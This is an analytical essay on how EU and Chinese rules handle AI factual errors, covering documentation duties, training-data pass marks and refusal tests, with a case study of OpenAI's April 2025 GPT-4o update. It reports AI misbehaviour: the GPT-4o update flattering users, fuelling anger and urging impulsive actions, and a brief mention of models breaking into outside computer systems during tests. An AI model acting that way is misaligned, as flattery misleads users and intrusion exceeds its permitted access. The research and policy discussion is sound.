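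*Article 55*, as published by the Future of Life Institute, requires these companies to evaluate their models, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks and their sources, report serious incidents, and protect their models against cyberattacks. Their technical documentation must include evaluation results and, where applicable, a description of fine-tuning.

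According to the Future of Life Institute's overview, Appendix 1.3.2 of the Code includes hallucination among "model propensities", which are tendencies in a model's behaviour that can be a source of systemic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also gives a model's "tendency to hallucinate" as an example of a propensity that providers must examine.

But hallucination is not one of the four risks that signatories must always assess. Those are:

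- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of control, where people can no longer correct a model or shut it down
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of the public or of decision-makers.

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, such as those to public health. Ordinary factual errors could in principle qualify, but the definition makes this difficult. A systemic risk has to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. Errors from a leading chatbot that millions of people ask about their medicines might well meet the last two conditions. But invented doses are not specific to advanced models, because small models produce them too, often at higher rates.

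A regulator could cite Li and colleagues' accuracy paradox and argue that people trust a leading model because it is accurate, which connects the harm to its capability. This argument is reasonable but stretches the definition, and the chapter's drafters want the Commission to state instead that the duties cover only risks specific to frontier capabilities.

So an ordinary factual error probably triggers no duty to reduce errors, unless hallucination contributes to a risk that does qualify. Suppose a provider finds that its model sometimes invents sensor readings when it helps to run power grids, and that this could cause blackouts in several countries. The provider would have to reduce that risk to an acceptable level, and an obvious way would be to make the model hallucinate less. It would not have to do the same for questions about medicines.

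### One wrong dose

Suppose a software company builds an assistant for community nurses on a leading model. A nurse asks for a child's daily dose of a rarely prescribed drug. The assistant answers 50 milligrams, but the approved leaflet lists 5. The correct figure appeared at most once in the model's training data, and the model's tuning favoured guessing over answering "I don't know". The company had not connected the assistant to a database of leaflets.

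| Document | What it could reveal about the error | Who receives it | What they could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | How the developer trained the model, and whether the data covered healthcare | The AI Office on request, and national authorities through it | Ask more questions or test the model |
| Information for companies building on the model | Whether the developer intended the model for medical use, and perhaps its known limits | The software company | Add a drug database, block dosing questions or choose another model |
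| Copyright policy | Nothing | The public, if the developer publishes a summary | Nothing |
| Public training summary | The main collections of data, but not whether a particular leaflet was in them | Anyone | Very little |
| Safety report on a systemic-risk model | Medical error rates, but only if the developer treated them as a systemic risk | The AI Office | Ask for further mitigation |
| Incident report | The question, the answer and the events that led to harm | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Press for a correction |

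The software company is best placed to prevent the error and could do so in an afternoon by blocking dosing questions, but it has to decide whether to block them with little information about the model's training. The AI Office can obtain much more, but only on request, and the form limits each request to items strictly necessary for the Office's tasks at the time. The Office would have little reason to ask about doses before someone is harmed.

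The software company can also request information from the developer. Under the Code, a signatory must supply the necessary documentation and any clarifications within 14 days unless it has a legitimate reason for delay. The company could usefully ask how often the model gives a wrong dose and how often it declines to answer, but the developer may never have measured these rates, and the Code doesn't clearly require it to.

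The public summary gives even less information. IDPC's *Commission presents template for General-Purpose AI model providers*, a notice from Malta's data protection authority, describes it as an overview that lists the main data collections. A pharmacist could perhaps learn from it that the developer had used a large medical dataset, but not whether the model had learned this dose.

If the nurse spots the mistake, there is no serious incident and probably no report. If she misses it and the child dies, a signatory with a systemic-risk model must report within 10 days of becoming aware that the model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion counts as awareness. The limit is 15 days if the child survives with serious harm, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach and 2 days for disruption to critical infrastructure. The signatory must describe the chain of events and include the inputs and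 outputs that contributed. It must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days after the matter is resolved.

This is the only document in the table that would contain the wrong dose. But it depends on the developer finding out about the error, and the conversation may be stored only on the software company's servers. There is also some legal doubt about whether the document would be due. Under the safety chapter, signatories should interpret every measure in light of the aim of managing systemic risk, and a developer might argue that one wrong dose falls outside that aim. That argument looks weak because there is a deadline that refers simply to the death of a person.

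### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then, it has been able to demand documents, access models to evaluate them and require corrective or risk-reducing measures, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's summary, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that refusing an information request is itself grounds for a fine. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

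The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. Two days later, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported details from an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology. The Commission had asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent model theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. It had also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. The Commission publicly confirmed the requests on 1 September. *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), an AFP report in The Star, described them as a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation.

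Later pressure also concerned security. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had broken into outside computer systems during tests. Asked about OpenAI's case on 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen (2026), *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. In November, the Commission sent both companies further questions about their incidents, according to Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. None of the publicly known questions concerns how often a model gives false answers.

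This is a sensible order of priorities for a small office. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety* gives the office's size shortly before the powers took effect. The lead drafters of the safety chapter had called for 100 people in the safety unit alone. Uuk describes an open letter whose supporters include the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They warn that the most demanding duties rest on companies' declarations about themselves, and call on the EU to build the capacity to check evaluation results. They also want the Commission to follow up its requests with evaluations, removal from the market and fines.

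Even the simplest document has been hard to obtain. In March 2026 an AI Office official said that larger providers had hesitated to share information, including the compulsory training summary (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). In August Euractiv wrote that many developers had published only a thin summary or none. Some of the Commission's requests went to companies that had published no summary, so enforcement may well improve the public record before it affects models' answers.

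For the software company in the example, the most useful new measure may be a reporting channel for companies that build on other firms' models. Mätzler says the AI Office launched it alongside a complaint tool and a whistleblower tool. A company that gets no usable answer about a model's limits can now report the problem to the Office. If enough companies complained about missing error rates, the Office would have a reason to decide what "a good understanding" of a model's limitations requires.

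### Does the paperwork change anything?

These documentation duties may not change how a model is trained. The Code requires the form to be ready before the model goes on the market, but most of the training is over by then, so a developer could train the model as it would have anyway and fill in the form afterward. Having to explain a design choice in writing could still influence the next model, though this would be more plausible if the form required the developer to explain how its training treats abstention.

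One part of Article 53 directly affects training, though its purpose is to protect copyright rather than improve accuracy. Under the Code's copyright chapter, a developer's web crawlers must obey robots.txt, a file that website owners use to keep crawlers out, and must not get around paywalls. If the publisher of a drug handbook reserves its rights and the developer doesn't buy a licence, the handbook stays out of the training data. There are good reasons to respect copyright, but doing so makes gaps in the data more likely.

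Documentation helps companies that build on models to act, provided it gives them the right information. Suppose nurses at a clinic ask 10,000 dosing questions a month. Model A answers 8% wrongly and declines 2%, while model B answers 2% wrongly and declines 20%. Choosing B would mean 600 fewer wrong answers a month and 1,800 more questions for a pharmacist. Most clinics would probably accept that, but a company can offer them the choice only if it knows both models' error and refusal rates.

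The company could measure the figures itself with a few hundred dosing questions and a set of verified answers. A careful company will do so, because the developer's general error rate may not hold for rare children's medicines. Documentation therefore matters most when a company would not have run its own test, or when it needs facts that no test reveals, such as a developer's decision to leave out medical data.

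The reply is less convincing for regulators. The AI Office can test a model and order changes, but only if it finds a breach of a duty or a systemic risk, and an ordinary wrong dose is probably neither. The Office's documents may be more useful to national authorities that supervise high-risk systems, which must meet an accuracy requirement once the postponed rules apply. The form provides for cases where one company makes the model and another makes the system.

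Applied to each cause in turn, the test gives these verdicts:

| Cause of unreliable answers | Closest duty | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Training objective that doesn't measure truth | Document what the model is designed to optimise for | Only creates a record |
| False, outdated or missing data | Document data curation and publish a training summary | Only creates a record |
| Facts too rare to learn reliably | The same data documents | Only creates a record |
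| New facts added in fine-tuning | Document the training process | Only creates a record |
| Tuning that rewards guessing | Document the training process | Only creates a record |
| Preference training that rewards flattery | Document the training process | Only creates a record, unless the result is serious enough to count as harmful manipulation |
| Use on tasks the model handles badly, without retrieval or another safeguard | Inform companies that build on the model | Acts on the cause, if the information is specific and the company would not have known it |
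| Errors that go unnoticed after release | Report serious incidents, for systemic-risk models only | Limits the harm, by helping to stop repeats |

The EU duties to document a model and to give information to other companies do not apply to open-source models without systemic risk. A software company that builds its assistant on such a model has to find out for itself how often the assistant invents doses.

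The Commission could change several of these assessments without a new law. Article 53 empowers it to amend Annexes XI and XII as technology develops, so it could require developers to tell both the AI Office and companies building on a model how often the model answers a set of factual questions correctly, answers incorrectly or declines to answer. It would also have to specify how to measure these rates, because otherwise each developer would choose a flattering test. The Commission can already specify measurement methods for the technical documentation under the same article, though the article singles out computing power and energy use.

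## China's rules on training data, annotation and testing before release

China requires companies to sample their training data and test a model's answers before public release, and it sets pass marks for both. The EU's rules on general-purpose models contain nothing similar. Most of China's pass marks concern prohibited content, such as incitement or pornography. The rules' effect on ordinary mistakes depends on which falsehoods count as prohibited and on several duties that have no pass mark.

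These duties apply to the "provider", which in Chinese law means whoever offers the service to the public. The provider may be the model's developer or a company that builds on someone else's model.

### From "true and accurate" to "effective measures"

The Chinese central government's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023) came out in April of that year and required that generated content "shall be true and accurate". Three months later, the final version, the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), required only "effective measures" to increase accuracy and reliability, depending on the type of service. Other duties became weaker too:

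| | April draft | July final version |
|---|---|---|
| Generated content | Must be true and accurate | Take effective measures to increase accuracy and reliability |
| Training data | Be able to ensure that it is true and accurate | Take effective measures to make it more true and accurate |
| After a bad answer | Filter it and prevent a repeat within three months, for any breach of the rules | Stop it, remove it and correct the model, for illegal content only and with no deadline |
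| Assessment before release | All services offered to the public | Services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people |

No provider could have complied with the draft. A chatbot that gives a million answers a day and gets 3% of them wrong would have broken the law 30,000 times a day. Retraining within three months would not have solved this, because a model corrected on one obscure person's birthday still gets others wrong. Read literally, the draft also prohibited fiction, because fiction is not true.

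The final version doesn't explain the change, but the new wording in effect allows for the fact that a provider can reduce errors in a language model but can't guarantee a true answer. It replaces a duty to achieve a result with a duty to follow a process. The change was sensible, but the Measures don't define "effective" or set an error rate, so it is hard to say when a provider has done too little.

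Another, less noticed change narrowed the draft's ban on "false information" to information that is both fake and harmful. A wrong date in an essay about the Tang dynasty would probably have broken the draft rule but not the final one.

### Four articles and a filing

Article 4 of the Interim Measures sets the general duty on accuracy and bans fake and harmful information. Article 7 requires providers to improve the truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of the data they use for pretraining and tuning. Article 8 covers annotation, in which people label data or write and rank sample answers for a model to learn from. It requires providers to give annotators clear rules, train them, assess the quality of their work and spot-check its accuracy.

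Article 14 requires providers that discover illegal content to stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities. A wrong drug dose is not illegal content merely because it is wrong, so this article does not normally require the provider to correct it. Users can complain about such an answer, and providers must handle complaints promptly.

Under Article 17, services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people need a security assessment, and their providers must file details of their algorithms with the authorities. The Measures do not apply to organisations that use generative AI without offering it to the public. A hospital whose nurses use an assistant internally is therefore exempt, even if the assistant gives wrong doses.

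Technical standards set out the details of the assessment. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published the first, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in February 2024. According to SESEC, a European office that follows Chinese standards, it gives clear criteria for the assessment under Article 17. Providers may assess themselves or hire someone else to do it. The assessor marks each requirement as met, not met or not applicable, and the provider submits the report when it files. If a provider assesses itself, its legal representative and the people responsible for the assessment and the legal review must sign the report.

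A provider that misses a requirement must explain why and, if its measures were inadequate, describe how it will meet the requirement later. The overall result is then "partially met". The document has no rule on whether the authorities must reject such a filing, so the pass marks may be less strict than they look.

In April 2025 China turned this document into a national standard, GB/T 45654, which took effect on 1 November 2025. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) is a recommended standard, but one of its stated purposes is to support filing. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft it. Two companion standards, GB/T 45652 on training data and GB/T 45674 on annotation, appeared on the same day.

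### Samples and pass marks

The main numerical tests are almost the same in the 2024 and 2025 versions. These are the 2025 figures:

| What the provider checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Each data source, before and after collection | A random sample of no fixed size | At most 5% illegal or harmful content |
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
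| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data of each type | 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions for human checks and 1,000 for software | 90% acceptable in both |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should not refuse | 300 | At most 5% refused |

Providers must also filter all their training data for illegal and harmful content. The test questions come from a bank of at least 2,000 that the provider assembles and should update every month, so a company that assesses itself uses questions it compiled.

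An acceptable answer is one that contains none of 31 listed risks. The risks fall into five groups: violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial violations, violations of other people's rights, and failure to meet the needs of sensitive services such as medical information. Three of them concern falsehood or unreliability in general:

- false and harmful information, in the first group
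- inaccurate content that grossly contradicts common scientific knowledge or "mainstream perception", in the fifth
- content without gross errors that is nevertheless too unreliable to help the user, also in the fifth.

The fifth group applies only to services with higher safety requirements, such as those for medical or financial information, psychological counselling and critical infrastructure. If a general chatbot gives the wrong year for a treaty, its answer probably contains none of the 31 risks.

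Even for a medical service, questions on these three risks can make up little of the test. The bank needs at least 50 questions on false and harmful information and 20 on each of the other two risks, for a total of 90 out of 2,000. A random draw of 1,000 would contain about 45 of them. A model that failed all 45 and passed everything else would score 95.5%, well above the pass mark. The real test could be stricter, because a provider can include more such questions, and a gross medical error in the answer to any other question would also count.

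Under a separate accuracy requirement in GB/T 45654, providers must use technical measures to bring answers closer to scientific knowledge and mainstream perception and to reduce errors. The wording has not changed since 2024. An assessor checks compliance by reading whether the provider's technical documents describe such measures, and does not have to count wrong answers.

### A source that is 15% wrong

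Suppose a provider wants to train a model on a large health website. Obscene advertisements and other prohibited content appear on 1% of its pages, and 15% contain factual errors, such as outdated doses and made-up statistics. The provider samples the site, finds that the prohibited content is below 5%, and accepts the site.

The 15% does not matter at this step because the limit covers only the first four groups of risks. An error would count toward the limit only if it were serious enough to be false and harmful information. If more than 4% of the pages promoted fake cancer cures, and these were not the pages with the advertisements, the total would exceed 5% and the provider would have to reject the site.

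The next check samples the whole training set. The 2024 version defines acceptable data as free of all 31 risks, so gross medical errors could count as a risk if the model is for a medical service. The 2025 version applies that definition only to the model's answers. Clean data from other sources can dilute the errors enough for the training set to pass. If the website supplies 10% of the training data and the rest is clean, only 1.5% of all items contain an error, and the data passes both checks. If the website supplies 30%, the share rises to 4.5% and the data fails. Both calculations assume that every error is gross, but an outdated dose may not be.

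The companion standard on training data, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025), goes a little further. It requires providers to assess the truthfulness of all their training data, although the Chinese term can also mean authenticity. But it doesn't limit how much of the data can be untruthful or require providers to exclude a source that does badly. An assessor looks for evidence that the assessment took place, so a provider could record that 15% of the pages are wrong and still train on them.

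### How much harm bad data does

A 2025 study in *Nature Medicine* found that even a tiny share of medical misinformation in training data degraded a model's answers. Percentage limits therefore seem poorly suited to the problem, since false claims about one drug may make up a negligible part of the data but most of what the model learns about that drug.

Random sampling is also bad at finding rare errors. If one item in 100,000 is false, a sample of 4,000 has about a 96% chance of containing none of them. Sampling can show that a source is generally poor, but finding a few dangerous claims requires a targeted search, such as checking everything in the data about each drug against an approved reference work.

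The training data standard recommends screening for poisoned data, which someone has planted to make a model perform badly or give wrong answers to particular inputs. A provider can skip this screening and still comply. The standard does require providers to keep batches of training data separate and label them. This could help a developer trace a wrong answer to its source, although usually only after someone has noticed the error.

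Even a strict rule requiring pretraining data to be true would prevent only some errors, because models also make up answers when the relevant facts rarely appear in accurate text.

California's AB 2013 requires less of developers, who must publish a description of their training data but need not check the data. A developer could describe the health website accurately without knowing that 15% of its pages are wrong. But anyone can read the description, whereas in China the provider explains its data to the authorities during an inspection. A researcher who knew the website was unreliable could warn the public about a model trained on it, so AB 2013 may do some good even if developers never change their data.

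### Stricter checks on tuning

The Chinese rules focus much more on factual errors in tuning data than in pretraining data. This is practical because tuning sets are far smaller and people can read a good part of them.

The training data standard requires providers to check tuning data for false knowledge. In specialised fields such as medicine, they must also find and deal with misleading, invented or altered content. If they train on text from another model, they must have a way to assess hallucination risk and deal with false knowledge that could mislead their own model.

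That last duty qualifies Xu's finding that neither China nor the EU has a targeted legal response to hallucination. The rule covers only AI-generated training data, but it mentions hallucination by name and addresses one of its causes. Xu lists only two Chinese technical standards, both from 2022. The newer ones were hard to find. In December 2025, over a month after the two companion standards took effect, CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) reported that CSET had still not seen a public copy of the full text of either.

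The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025) requires the factual statements in sample answers to be accurate and up to date. Someone other than the original annotator must review the work, and the organisation must check every batch by hand. Annotators must redo any content the checkers find inaccurate.

The same standard treats an annotator's answer to an unanswerable question as a defect. A model can learn to guess from such answers, because if every sample question has a confident answer, the training data contains no examples of declining. Jha and colleagues had to add such examples before they could train one of their small models to abstain.

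In one of the standard's examples, a user asks how to build a perpetual motion machine. The preferred answer explains that such a machine would violate the laws of thermodynamics, while the rejected answer gives design steps and wishes the user success. Training on pairs like this should make a model less likely to accept a false premise.

These checks still miss some causes of unreliable output. A developer can use flawless sample answers and later train the model with automatic scoring that rewards lucky guesses. Gekhman and colleagues found that training on new facts can also damage a model's existing knowledge, even when those facts are true, and a check for false knowledge would not flag them.

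Compliance is also difficult to check. For tuning data, an assessor samples at least 10% of the collection records and checks that each contains a conclusion about false knowledge. This confirms that someone reviewed the data, but not that they reviewed it well.

### When "I don't know" might count as a refusal

GB/T 45654 requires models to refuse extreme questions and obvious attempts to obtain illegal or harmful content, and to answer all others. The test includes 300 questions that a model should answer, on subjects such as geography, history, culture and health, and the model may refuse at most 15 of them.

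The limit prevents a provider from passing the safety test with a model that refuses almost everything. But the standard does not define a refusal. If an assessor counts "I don't know" as one, a model that gives that answer to 6% of the questions fails, while a model that guesses on the same questions passes this part of the test. The provider would then have a reason to train its model to guess, even though the annotation standard treats a forced answer as a defect.

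The conflict might not matter much in practice, because the provider chooses the questions and can pick ones its model answers easily. Still, counting refusals and admissions of ignorance separately would be a simple way to remove it.

### Truth and permitted content

Critics argue that these rules are mainly about controlling content. The legal and media scholars Zou and Zhang write that the Interim Measures particularly address risks to "information content safety and security". CSET concludes that the standards reflect the Chinese leadership's concern that AI will produce content the Communist Party finds objectionable.

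The rules are stricter about illegal or harmful content than about accuracy. Annotators redo a batch if it contains inaccurate answers, but the provider must discard the whole batch if it contains illegal or harmful content. A model must also pass a 1,000-question test for prohibited content, while the provider only needs a document to show that it has worked on accuracy.

The rules may make answers on some subjects less truthful. The questions that a model should not refuse include some about China's political system and history, and the 31 risks include harm to the national image. An accurate account of an embarrassing event might therefore fail the content test, while a refusal would count against the model in the refusal test. The easiest way to pass both tests is to give a bland or misleading answer. The 2024 version also banned training on information that the authorities had blocked,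 which leaves gaps in what a model can learn.

"Mainstream perception" is an awkward measure of accuracy for a related reason. It could penalise a correct answer that contradicts a popular belief or an official position, although it works well enough for claims about perpetual motion machines.

There is still a reasonable case for the rules. Few other rules anywhere make providers test a model before release using fixed sample sizes and pass marks. Chinese providers already need question banks, human checkers and new assessments after important updates, and they could use all of these to test factual accuracy as well.

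*Testing and evaluation for metrics and methods* (2025), from China's State Administration for Market Regulation, is a standard for measuring the performance of large models, including their truthfulness. It requires at least 200 test items for each ability, and testers run the test three times and average the results. For some tasks, people also rate the truthfulness of answers from 1 (pure fabrication) to 5 (complete agreement with the facts). But this standard has no pass mark, and the safety standard does not require providers to use it before release. A regulator that wanted fewer wrong answers could begin by requiring providers of health services to report these scores when they file.

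CSET doubts that providers will always follow the existing rules strictly while they are rushing to release new models. There is little public evidence either way, because the assessment reports go to the authorities.

### Verdicts

| Duty | Verdict on ordinary factual errors |
|---|---|
| Take effective measures to improve accuracy | Only creates a record, if the developer was already doing so |
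| Reject sources with over 5% illegal or harmful content | Does not apply, except to falsehoods that count as harmful |
| Assess the truthfulness of training data | Only creates a record |
| Find and deal with false knowledge in tuning data, including AI-generated data | Acts on the cause |
| Check sample answers for accuracy and for forced answers | Acts on the cause |
| Pass the test of model answers | Does not apply to general chatbots; acts on the cause, weakly, for medical and other sensitive services |
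| Correct illegal content after discovering it | Does not apply, unless the false answer is also illegal |
| Describe training data under California's AB 2013 | Only creates a record |

The two clearest successes depend heavily on the companion standards, which GB/T 45654 mentions only as documents that providers may use alongside it. GB/T 45654 itself requires providers to check annotated data by hand and redo inaccurate work, so that part has a firmer link to the filing. The rule against forced answers and the hallucination check on AI-generated data appear only in the companion standards, so a provider could ignore both and still meet every requirement of the main standard.

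## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and the oversight of tuning

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model that ran in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because the new version flattered its users. The company then published two accounts of how this fault, introduced in fine-tuning, got past its tests. Much of the fault seems to have come from what the training rewarded, so checks on the accuracy of tuning data, like China's, would probably have missed it.

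### A reward for being liked

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company tunes its models. The company first trains a pretrained model on good answers written by people or by existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning: the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure, for example, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weight OpenAI gives each signal affects how the finished model behaves.

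The April update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One of them added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

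An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest correction scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If approval makes up 10% of the total, the correction wins 0.76 to 0.54. If approval makes up 50%, the flattering answer wins 0.70 to 0.60, although only the weighting has changed.

The updated model praised people too much, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published a few days earlier, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

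### Why the tests did not stop it

OpenAI ran several kinds of checks before the release. Its standard test sets, including those on behaviour, gave generally good results. It also ran an A/B test, giving a small share of users the new version and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like the new version.

The A/B test was badly suited to finding this fault. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, preferences between answers and patterns of use, so it relied partly on the same kind of approval that training had rewarded. A model can win approval by being more useful or more flattering, and these measures don't distinguish between the two. OpenAI later acknowledged that the test lacked the right signals.

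Some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, although some were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time but had no test for it in its release process. Its safety tests could block a release, but they dealt mostly with malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. It used its hallucination tests mainly to track progress. The company therefore had to weigh good quantitative results against a few people's impressions, and it relied on the quantitative results.

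OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it knew that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also seems to have changed its training. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a study of 106 models, cites OpenAI's technical document on GPT-5 as the source for a reward signal aimed at reducing sycophancy. No AI law had required these changes, and OpenAI remains free to weaken them.

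### How approval becomes agreement

Researchers had described the underlying problem well before the incident. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all long since superseded. The assistants gave warmer feedback on arguments that the user claimed to like, and when the user attributed a famous poem to the wrong poet, they often repeated the error in their analysis. When the user asked "Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Even a hesitant suggestion of a wrong answer reduced accuracy by up to 27%.

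To test whether human preferences could be responsible, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset in which people had chosen the answer they preferred from each pair. They had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and fitted a statistical model to predict people's choices from these comparisons. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user's views was among the most predictive features, but people also favoured truthful answers.

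During training, developers usually score answers with a second program, called a preference model, instead of having people score every one. The preference model is trained to predict which answers people would choose. Sharma and colleagues tested the preference model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer endorsing the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the correction higher when the correction also explained why the user was wrong, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the flattering answer higher 45% of the time. People also became less reliable at choosing the true answer as the misconceptions got harder.

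Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what happens when training pursues such scores. ("RLHF" is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) In their idealised account, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is its reward and β measures how strongly the training pursues rewards, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If all answers that agree with a user's false belief earn the same reward, and all corrections earn another, their result simplifies to:

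share agreeing after training = p·e^(βΔ) / (p·e^(βΔ) + 1 − p)

Here p is the share of answers that agreed before training, and Δ is the reward for agreeing minus the reward for correcting.

| Agreeing before training | Reward gap Δ | After weak training (β = 2) | After strong training (β = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | +0.5 | 54% | 76% |
| 30% | −0.5 | 14% | 5% |
| 1% | +0.5 | 3% | 7% |

The same training can therefore increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on which answers the reward favours. A model that almost never agreed with the falsehood before training changes little. The rewards for real answers vary within each group, and under strong training a few flattering answers with very high scores can reverse the result.

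Shapira and colleagues then measured the gap by generating 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of a set of questions and scoring them with publicly available reward models. In each question, the user hinted at a wrong answer or challenged a right one. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the others. This could help explain why Sharma's group found that some forms of sycophancy rose during Claude 2's reinforcement learning and others did not.

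They also conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who asks the question also rates the answer. Someone who holds a misconception is likely to prefer an answer that repeats it, while an independent rater may not. They do not test this, but it fits the GPT-4o update well, because thumbs-up clicks come from the people who asked.

A developer could correct the reward by subtracting a penalty whenever an answer endorses a false belief. In the first row of the table, a penalty of 0.5 would cancel the gap and keep the share of agreeing answers at 30%. Applying the penalty requires software that recognises agreement even when the model expresses it through selective emphasis. Otherwise, training might teach the model to flatter in ways the software misses.

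### Other sources of flattery

Most sycophancy may not come from preference training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) studied three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters whose developers had released copies from successive stages of training. They tested whether each copy abandoned correct answers under pressure, echoed the user's opinions or gave overly supportive personal advice.

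In all nine comparisons (three models on three tests), the copy trained only on sample answers already had at least 92% of its sycophancy score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, and lowered it in most of the others. One model's largest increase on the opinion test, 11.7 points, came from a later stage that rewarded answers a computer could check.

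The sample answers are a plausible source. Yang and colleagues identified a pattern of internal activity associated with sycophancy and measured how strongly each training dataset activated it. For every model, the four datasets that activated this pattern most strongly consisted of sample answers. The models also trained on 7 to 43 times as many sample answers as preference examples. However, larger models that had been through preference training wrote many of the sample answers, so the small models may have inherited some of its effects.

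*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) gives another reason for caution. It found that the preferred answers in three preference datasets were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common. The preference for validation was often largest where agreeing was appropriate, so people sometimes like an answer that agrees with them because it is correct.

A model that learned most of its sycophancy from sample answers can still become much more sycophantic when its developer changes the rewards, so none of this rules out the reward changes in the GPT-4o update as a cause. But OpenAI changed several things at once, so how much the thumbs-up data contributed is uncertain. For a regulator, requiring tests of the finished model would be safer than restricting one training method.

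### A threshold measured in computing power

EU law covers tuning mainly when it uses a lot of computing power. A company that modifies someone else's model can become the provider of the modified version and take on a provider's duties. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) limit this to modifications that significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold for such a change is training that uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

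The European Commission gives a simple formula for estimating the number of operations in the training of many large language models: 6 × parameters × tokens. Parameters are the numbers that a model learns, and tokens are the chunks of text it trains on. For a model with 70 billion parameters, this gives:

| Training | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
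| Threshold for a modifier | 5 trillion | 2.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Typical small tuning job | 100 million | 4.2 × 10¹⁹ |

The threshold is 50,000 times the computing power the tuning job would use. If the company doesn't know how much computing power the original training took and can't estimate it, a fixed threshold applies instead. The lower of the two fixed thresholds, for models without systemic risk, is about 3.3 × 10²² operations, still some 800 times what this job would use.

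The rule is defensible because companies can estimate computing power before they start, and making every firm that adapts a model write the documentation expected of a large developer would be excessive. The Commission concedes that few modifications currently meet the criterion and describes it as mainly forward-looking. But computing power is a poor guide to sycophancy, because a company could train on the same number of tokens with a reward for either accuracy or customer satisfaction, and the formula would give the same result for both.

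Even a company that passed the threshold would take on the heavier duties to assess and reduce risks only if the original model posed a systemic risk.

None of this would have applied to the GPT-4o update, because OpenAI was updating its own model. The Commission treats everything a developer does to its model after pretraining begins as part of that model's lifecycle, regardless of how much computing power is used, so an update does not create a new provider. The developer must still keep its documentation current and, if the model poses a systemic risk, continue to assess and reduce that risk, with more thorough assessments before key decisions.

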